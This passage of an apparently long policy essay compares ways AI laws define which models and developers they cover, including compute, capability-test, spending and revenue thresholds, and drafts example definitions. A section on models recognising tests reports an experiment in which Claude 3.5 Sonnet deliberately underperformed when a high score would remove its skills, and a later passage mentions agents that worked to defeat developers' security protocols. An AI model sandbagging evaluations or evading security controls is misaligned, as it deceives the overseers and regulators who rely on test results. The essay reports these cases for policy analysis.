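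A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do, and the limit depends on how hard the testers tried. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that models like o1 reliably do better on many tasks when they have more time to think.

Suppose a law covers any model that can break into at least half of a set of test computers. A model has a one in ten chance of breaking into each computer at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the testers allow one attempt per computer, the model gets into about 10% of them and the law doesn't apply. If they allow 20 attempts, its chance of getting into each computer is:

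1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

A model that falls below a capability threshold when tested with one attempt can be well above it when allowed more. A real attacker would have no reason to stop after one attempt, but a developer that wanted to stay outside the law would have a reason to test it that way. A drafter who chooses a capability test therefore also has to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools and the amount of extra training, and these details would go out of date faster than a compute threshold.

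Good tests are also getting harder to build. The evaluator METR rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Testing them means writing tasks that long and finding skilled people to attempt them, to establish how hard the tasks are.

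#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests until 2015 because engineers had programmed them to. An AI model might do it without anyone intending it.

In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and a document describing the consequences of its score. The model answered 99% correctly when the document gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when the document said that a high score would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills. This is evidence that a model can hide an ability, but it doesn't show that models often do, because Apollo set up the situation deliberately. A legal threshold would create a fairly similar situation, however, because a high score would have consequences for the model and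 its developer, and models can learn about the law from their training data.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's tests of a later model, considering its awareness of its situation alongside its dangerous abilities. He agreed with the level of safeguards Anthropic chose, but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next model.

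#### Timing and incentives

A capability threshold makes it hard to determine early whether a model is covered, and dangerous abilities may appear partway through training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that such a threshold would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that never tests whether its model can design a virus would have no result that brings it under the law. The public currently depends on AI companies to investigate these abilities and report their findings.

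A law could get around this by requiring tests for every model above a simpler threshold, such as a level of compute, and basing further duties on the results. Models below that threshold would be exempt from both the tests and the further duties.

### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by regulating large developers. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

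They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because drug development is slow and a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Banks change their products constantly, and a management mistake can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution rather than to each product.

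Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it train its own powerful models, or an employee might sabotage an AI company's safety systems. A company might also own a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither might be alarming alone, and the weaker one could be far below any compute threshold, but a regulator that supervised the whole company could examine the risk of using them together.

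A regulator can determine early whether a company meets a research spending threshold, because companies set budgets in advance. Legislators can understand the measure without knowing how models work, and auditors can check it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten leading companies in the United States and expect that list to change more slowly than the list of leading models.

The California academics were more doubtful, warning that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players", as quoted by Inside Global Tech. The legal think tank LawAI, commenting on an earlier draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. Both were writing when compute was a better guide to ability than it is now. But the worry about key players still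 applies, because better algorithms and distillation let a company spend less to reach the same level of ability.

The spending threshold also matters. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute test either, but Reason Foundation reports that it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on any one model. The bill would cover a company that spends $400 million, but that company would fall well outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause.

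The clause counts the spending of an "individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates, so a group could split $1.2 billion equally between two subsidiaries and keep both below the threshold. A drafter could fix this by adding affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 already does with their revenue.

A harder problem is that "covered" research means work on models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. This is again a test of generality, with the same result for biological design tools as in the EU. Ball and Ramakrishnan state that they are not addressing narrow systems.

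### Revenue

Revenue is easier to verify than research spending but less accurate, because a company can spend on research for years before it sells much. SB 53 uses revenue only to choose which frontier developers have the heavier duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, puts a revenue threshold into the definition of "frontier developer" itself. Under that bill, a company with an extremely capable model and no sales would have no duties as a frontier developer, not even the light ones it has in California.

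Some proposals count only revenue from AI. This excludes a supermarket chain that trains one model, but a search company would have to estimate how much of its advertising income comes from the AI answers above the adverts, and two honest accountants could give very different figures.

### Users and uses

The number of users shows how widely a model's faults would spread. The EU's annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But a developer can't know the number before release, and may never know it for a model that people can download. The measure also leaves out a model that a company uses only internally, which might be its most capable one.

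Use is the natural measure for decisions about people, since the harm to a rejected applicant comes from how an employer uses the software. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why use is a less suitable measure for the dangers of frontier models. A model that has learned to deceive people learned it during training, and the customer who later uses it would have difficulty noticing. Legislators would also have to predict what people will do with a technology whose main feature is its many uses.

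Critics of laws that regulate uses of AI think these laws tend to cover too much. Texas's House Bill 1709, which the state's legislature considered until March 2025, would have covered AI that could have a material impact on someone's access to a job. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advert. That criticism is fair, but it applies largely to the broad wording of the Texas bill. Colorado's 2026 act excludes advertising and still covers hiring software.

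### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for federal legislation, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, introduced it in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block them if they fail.

The framework covers developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. According to the framework, a threshold based on capability may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

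In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the bill represented the framework's proposals. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected the next day that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

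On 30 November, David Sacks repeated the objection, saying that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, so Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 is 100 times too low to single them out. He said smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much stronger systems, a cost that established companies could bear more easily (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

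Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 operations. At a chip rental price of $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $16 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the framework also has conditions on size, so a start-up that spends $200 million a year on research and earns $50 million falls outside it, however much compute it uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also noted that the combined threshold covers only a small number of companies. His objection would be much stronger if the final bill dropped the conditions on size.

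Spending on AI is growing quickly, so a fixed $1 billion threshold will cover more companies each year. The framework doesn't say whether adapting someone else's model counts as "developing" it. If it does, a large firm that spends heavily on AI and customises an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP might be covered, even though it works nowhere near the frontier. A definition could exclude such companies by counting only the compute they added themselves.

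Anthropic's compute disclosure of 4 December also weakens Sacks's comparison with 10^27. Some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times as much compute as a 10^25 threshold, so a threshold near 10^27 would not cover them.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the draft bill would override state frontier AI laws, including SB 53. If the bill kept the framework's size conditions, a start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent less than $1 billion on research would lose its light duties in California and gain none under the bill. In this respect the draft could cover fewer start-ups than California law does, although Sacks attacked it for covering too many.

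Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill for other reasons, mainly because it would make dangerous models hard to block. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces four criticisms that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered. They concern state law, the power to block models, the minimum harm and updates, but not the compute line. Amodei had already answered the general charge that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors, saying in August that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

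OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June and doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the 10^25 line. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the blueprint gives far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on threshold definitions or measurement methods.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing voluntary limits on pretraining loss instead. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Regulators enforcing a statute would also need a common sample of text that no developer had trained on, because loss depends on the text used to measure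 it.

Independent researchers also disagree about what a threshold should measure. LawAI would keep compute and add other measures, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace compute with spending. Ball wrote the paper before he worked at the White House and took his current job at OpenAI.

The argument is somewhat urgent because the federal government is already intervening without a definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't predict unspecified criteria before training, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials applied them correctly.

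### Four models against the measures

Suppose four developers each finish a model in the same month:

- **Model A** is a general model from a large laboratory. It took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the laboratory has billions in revenue and millions of users.
- **Model B** is a general model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and advanced the frontier. It comes from a start-up that spent $1.5 billion on research last year, earned $50 million and has a few hundred business customers.
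- **Model C** is a small general model distilled from a larger one. By the law's own count it took 10^24 FLOP. Its developer has 30 employees and a free chat app with 3 million users.
- **Model D** designs proteins and does nothing else. It took 10^24 FLOP and comes from a biotechnology company that spends $40 million a year on research and has 300 laboratories as customers.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
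|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Compute above 10^25 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Tests of general ability | Caught | Caught | Depends on the line | Missed |
| Tests of help with biological weapons | Probably caught | Probably caught | Depends on what it learned | Probably caught |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
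| Revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| More than 1 million users | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Use in hiring or credit | Only if someone uses it that way | Only if someone uses it that way | Only if someone uses it that way | Missed |
| Anthropic's combined test | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Nearly every measure covers Model A. Current American law misses Model B, but either a lower compute threshold or a spending test would cover it. The revenue test would also cover Model B if a large laboratory had built it, but SB 53 applies that test only to companies that already have a model above 10^26.

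A threshold based on user numbers covers Model C, but the number of users has little to do with how dangerous the model is. If it inherited its teacher model's knowledge of hacking, it would be as useful to a criminal whether it had 3,000 users or 3 million. Only testing can show whether it did, and its developer, which has 30 employees, could argue that it can't afford serious tests. A public body could test such models, starting with those that many people download.

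Model D falls below every threshold based on size, and most tests of ability don't cover it because it has only one ability. Combining measures doesn't help if a model has to meet all of them, as in Anthropic's proposal. A law that applied if a model met *any* of several tests could cover Model D, but only if one of those tests concerned biology.

Lawmakers have had a usable example since 2023, when President Biden's executive order, the source of the 10^26 figure in state law, set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. That threshold would have covered Model D, which used ten times as much compute. Developers know their training data in advance, so they can tell early whether a model will meet the test. They could probably avoid it, though, by adding enough ordinary text that the model is no longer trained "primarily" on biological data.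 California, New York and Illinois adopted the order's larger number but not the smaller one.

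## Keeping a definition current

California's legislature kept the power to change the figure of 10^26 operations that it copied into SB 53. EU lawmakers gave the European Commission the power to change the EU's figure, and Colorado's legislature let the attorney general explain what "materially influence" means. These choices affect how soon a definition can catch up with the technology and whom reformers have to persuade.

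| Device | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: move the 10^25 line | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No deadline, then three to six months for objections | Changes in algorithms, hardware and the state of the art | Apparently not |
| EU: designate a model below the line | Commission | No deadline | Listed criteria; alerts from a scientific panel | No announced case |
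| EU: rebut the presumption above the line | Commission | Provider argues its case when it notifies, within two weeks | Provider's arguments | No announced success |
| California: annual report | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Normally a year from advice to effect | Public submissions, research, other laws | First report due 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: agency rules | Attorney general | Several months | Written comments and a hearing | Drafts only |
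| EU: records on smaller models | AI Office chooses what to request | On request | Provider's own documents | First requests to model providers in August 2026 |

### The Commission's powers

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026.

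It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. It may also need to rise, because cheaper computing lets more companies cross it with unremarkable models. The European Commission says it aims to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that it could change the number or add further thresholds. That aim favours a higher number, since GPT-4 crossed the current one in 2023. But Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, so the Commission couldn't raise the threshold very far without excluding some of the most advanced models.

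The Commission makes a change of this kind through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This isn't much faster than urgent legislation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which faced an approaching deadline, went from proposal to law in about eight months.

The European Commission (2025) explains that it can also adapt the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and must review it every year. It can add uses only within the areas the list already names. Software that ranks applicants for a private flat might qualify, because one of those areas is access to essential private services. But the Commission can't amend Article 3, which defines "deep fake" and "general-purpose AI model". It can only issue guidelines interpreting those definitions, so no delegated act could bring a protein-design model under either one.

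#### Models below and above the line

The Commission can designate a single model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Union's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider. If the Commission doesn't know the training compute, it can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training, which helps when a developer publishes nothing. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

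The Commission could designate a small distilled model with millions of users, for example, but it would have to show that the model's abilities or impact match those of the leading models. It has sponsored research on one criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025). Lack of staff may limit designations more than lack of evidence. Just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the whole evaluation unit had 36 people.

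The presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP presents systemic risk is rebuttable. Its provider can argue that the model exceptionally presents no such risk, perhaps because its abilities now lag well behind the best. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider can't postpone them by drawing out a weak case. As the best models improve, the Commission could release ordinary models one by one without changing the threshold.

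### California's annual report

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by making rules (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, July 2025). The final law dropped that power, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The Department of Technology now recommends changes every year, and only the Legislature can adopt them.

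The California Department of Technology reviews three terms: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". SB 53 also directs it to align them with any federal definitions, as far as that fits the law's purposes. If Congress added a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer, as one draft bill would, the department would have to decide whether a definition that excludes a start-up with no sales still fits those purposes.

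"Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" are not on the list, so the annual review can't directly fix the reporting trigger that missed the Hugging Face break-in. The department accepted public submissions only until the end of May 2026, before the break-in and Anthropic's disclosure about compute. It must assess recent evidence, so it can consider both, but outsiders who used its form could not comment on either. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed due dates up to 2039 and no filed reports.

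Even a prompt recommendation would take effect slowly. If the department proposed a lower threshold on 1 January 2027, the Legislature could pass a bill by the autumn, and the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028. If compute efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need about a sixth of the compute they needed in January 2027 to reach the same ability.

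### The November recommendations

In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. It led to the Government Operations Agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which four outside experts advised on. According to the Governor of California, the report recommends that:

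- the state, and not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies
- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment
- companies report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting their models down
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input

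The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

Baseline standards for all AI companies would cover dangerous small models that compute thresholds miss, but they would also make "AI company" the new threshold definition. The governor's announcement doesn't define the term, which could loosely include a travel firm that has adapted an open model for customer service. The announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so legislators may end up with a broad definition for the standards and a narrower one for the testing, which would again require a measure of power.

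No Californian bill has followed yet. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) shows that the 2026 session had already closed. The new Legislature first meets on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

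Congress has three comparable proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would require models to meet standards that the government sets and can revise. Its emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

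### Agency rules and records

Writing rules can take an agency a long time even when it starts promptly. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August, but they were still in draft nearly seven months after the governor signed SB 26-189. Later changes should be easier, because the attorney general can amend a rule after notice and a hearing, without a new statute. The legislature keeps some control, since new agency rules in Colorado lapse unless it renews them in a yearly bill.

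Whoever updates a definition needs to know about the systems it excludes. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP must keep documentation that includes the compute and energy they used, and the AI Office can ask for it. The office could use these records to check whether models just under the threshold are catching up with those above it. But open-source models below the threshold are generally exempt, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

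California requires nothing similar below 10^26, so its officials depend on voluntary statements like Anthropic's. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people unprotected. They say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover. Light reporting duties below the main threshold would give it evidence for that decision. AEI favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

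### Objections to flexible definitions

Companies need to know whether a law covers them before they commit money. A compute threshold lets them work this out early, but a company just below it has less certainty if the regulator can also designate models under the threshold. The loss is smaller if a designation applies only from a stated date and the regulator publishes its reasons. India's ministry gave platforms ten days to adapt to its new definition of synthetic media, which is hard to defend for anything short of an emergency. If a developer has already published a model's weights, they can't be recalled, so a designation comes too late for several of the duties.

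The alternative to a flexible definition may be even less certain. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new federal process for advanced models, many of whose details were confidential. Companies can at least read an open standard and the decisions published under it.

In American constitutional law, this complaint takes the form of a vagueness challenge. A law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Courts apply this test most strictly to laws on crimes and speech, which is partly why California's election deepfake law failed, and they tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs, noting that a business can often find out what a rule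 means by asking the authority. Drafters can build on that reasoning by letting developers request a ruling in advance and by starting penalties only after a designation.

Some lawyers object that an unelected agency shouldn't decide whom a law binds. The EU's treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. The power to change the compute threshold seems to qualify, because the Act fixes the principle (abilities that match those of the most advanced models) and the number only approximates it. A power to redefine "deep fake" would be much harder to justify. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A federal bill that relies on a regulator to keep its definitions current should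 therefore grant that power explicitly.

So far, governments have mostly narrowed their AI rules. The Commission raised its proposed line for general-purpose models tenfold after consulting industry, the EU narrowed "safety component", California's privacy agency narrowed its definition of automated decisions, and Colorado replaced its first act with a lighter one. David Sacks worries about regulatory creep, complaining that Anthropic's threshold will "eventually sweep in" most of Silicon Valley. Fixed numbers can creep because computing gets cheaper and more companies cross them every year. An expiry date on each designation would make the regulator justify it again, but would also take staff time.

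Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a more serious problem. Regulators get most of their evidence from developers, and the pool of experts is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Cal OES, which receives California's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that any of them did anything wrong. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of relying on AI evaluators. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, a definition based on test results would depend on people with a reason to please the developers.

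Leaving every change to the legislature doesn't prevent lobbying from weakening a definition, since Winshell found that lobbying weakened SB 53 while it was still a bill. Publicity helps more. California's Department of Technology has said it may publish the submissions it receives, including the submitters' names, and the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert without waiting for a company to come forward.

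### Three illustrative redrafts

The wording below is illustrative, and no legislature has proposed it. In each definition, paragraph (a) is a clear-cut test that a company can check for itself, and paragraph (b) is an open-ended test that an official or a court applies to cases that paragraph (a) misses.

#### A frontier model

> "Covered model" means (a) a foundation model that a developer and its affiliates trained with more than 10^26 operations of their own, including any they used to generate its training data; or (b) any other AI model, general-purpose or not, that the Department designates in a published decision because tests show that it gives users substantially more help in causing a catastrophe than tools already available to the public. A designation lapses after two years unless the Department renews it.

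SB 53 misses a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP that could help someone make a toxin more potent. Paragraph (b), which isn't limited to general models, would cover it. A travel company that adapts a large open model to answer customers' questions is a harmless case. Paragraph (a) counts only the company's own compute, and the chatbot is no more useful to a terrorist than the original model, which anyone can download.

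Counting only a developer's own compute also creates a gap that SB 53 doesn't have. A company could take another developer's model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, train it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay outside (a), although the total is above the threshold.

A worse flaw in the backstop is that once one dangerous model is freely available, the Department couldn't designate the next one, because it gives users no more help than the first. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could find in libraries in 2025, would avoid this problem but would eventually cover a great many ordinary models. The Department can also test only the models it knows about, which may exclude those a company never releases.

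#### An intimate synthetic image

> "Intimate synthetic image" means an image or video, made or altered with software, that realistically shows a real person without that person's consent, in any setting and with or without a label, if it (a) shows the person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, buttocks or female nipples, or shows the person in sexually explicit conduct; or (b) does not relate to a matter of public concern and presents the person in a way that a reasonable person in the same position would find sexually degrading.

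If a man uses an app to make a fake picture of a colleague in underwear and passes it round the office, neither the EU's ban on undressing tools nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers the picture. Part (b) of the definition normally would. The definition rightly doesn't cover a newspaper that uses AI to sharpen a photograph of a swimmer at a race without asking her, because she is wearing a swimsuit and an ordinary sports picture isn't degrading.

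Paragraph (b) would work badly in a ban on tools. An online shop's virtual fitting room also shows customers in underwear, and its provider can't know in advance which pictures someone will use to humiliate a colleague. Paragraph (b) is better suited to civil claims and court-ordered removal, where a judge can look at what happened. In a criminal law, American courts might well find it too vague. Platforms with 48 hours to decide would probably remove too much. The exception for public concern would leave some politicians and celebrities with less protection than the office worker. An obscene cartoon of her would still fall outside the definition, however many colleagues saw it.

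#### An automated decision

> "Software-assisted decision" means a decision about a person's job, home, education, credit or health care in which (a) software rejected the person, or the decision-maker, before deciding, could see a score, ranking or recommendation that software had made about the person; or (b) the decision-maker relied mainly on other material that software had produced about the person, without checking it against the original.

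A recruiter might read only a chatbot's three-line summaries of 500 résumés, and one summary might leave out the applicant's most relevant job. Colorado's 2026 act and New York City's law would probably both exclude the chatbot, but (b) covers the recruiter's decision. (b) doesn't cover an employer whose software only stores applications and books interviews while the recruiter reads the original résumés.

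Under (a), nobody has to work out whether a score counted for 33% or 34%. Employers also have a sensible way to avoid coverage, which is to have recruiters record their decisions before they can see the score. This answers Crenshaw's objection that a recruiter agreeing with a program doesn't prove the program influenced the recruiter.

The drawback is that paragraph (a) also covers a recruiter who sees the score and ignores it, and an online form that turns away nurses without a licence. Such broad coverage would be tolerable only with light duties, such as a notice and a stored record, and applicants may stop reading notices that come with every job. Paragraph (b) has the old problem that only the employer knows what the recruiter read. A log of which résumés she opened would help, although it wouldn't show how carefully she read them. People who never applied because software didn't show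 them the advert would still have no decision to complain about.
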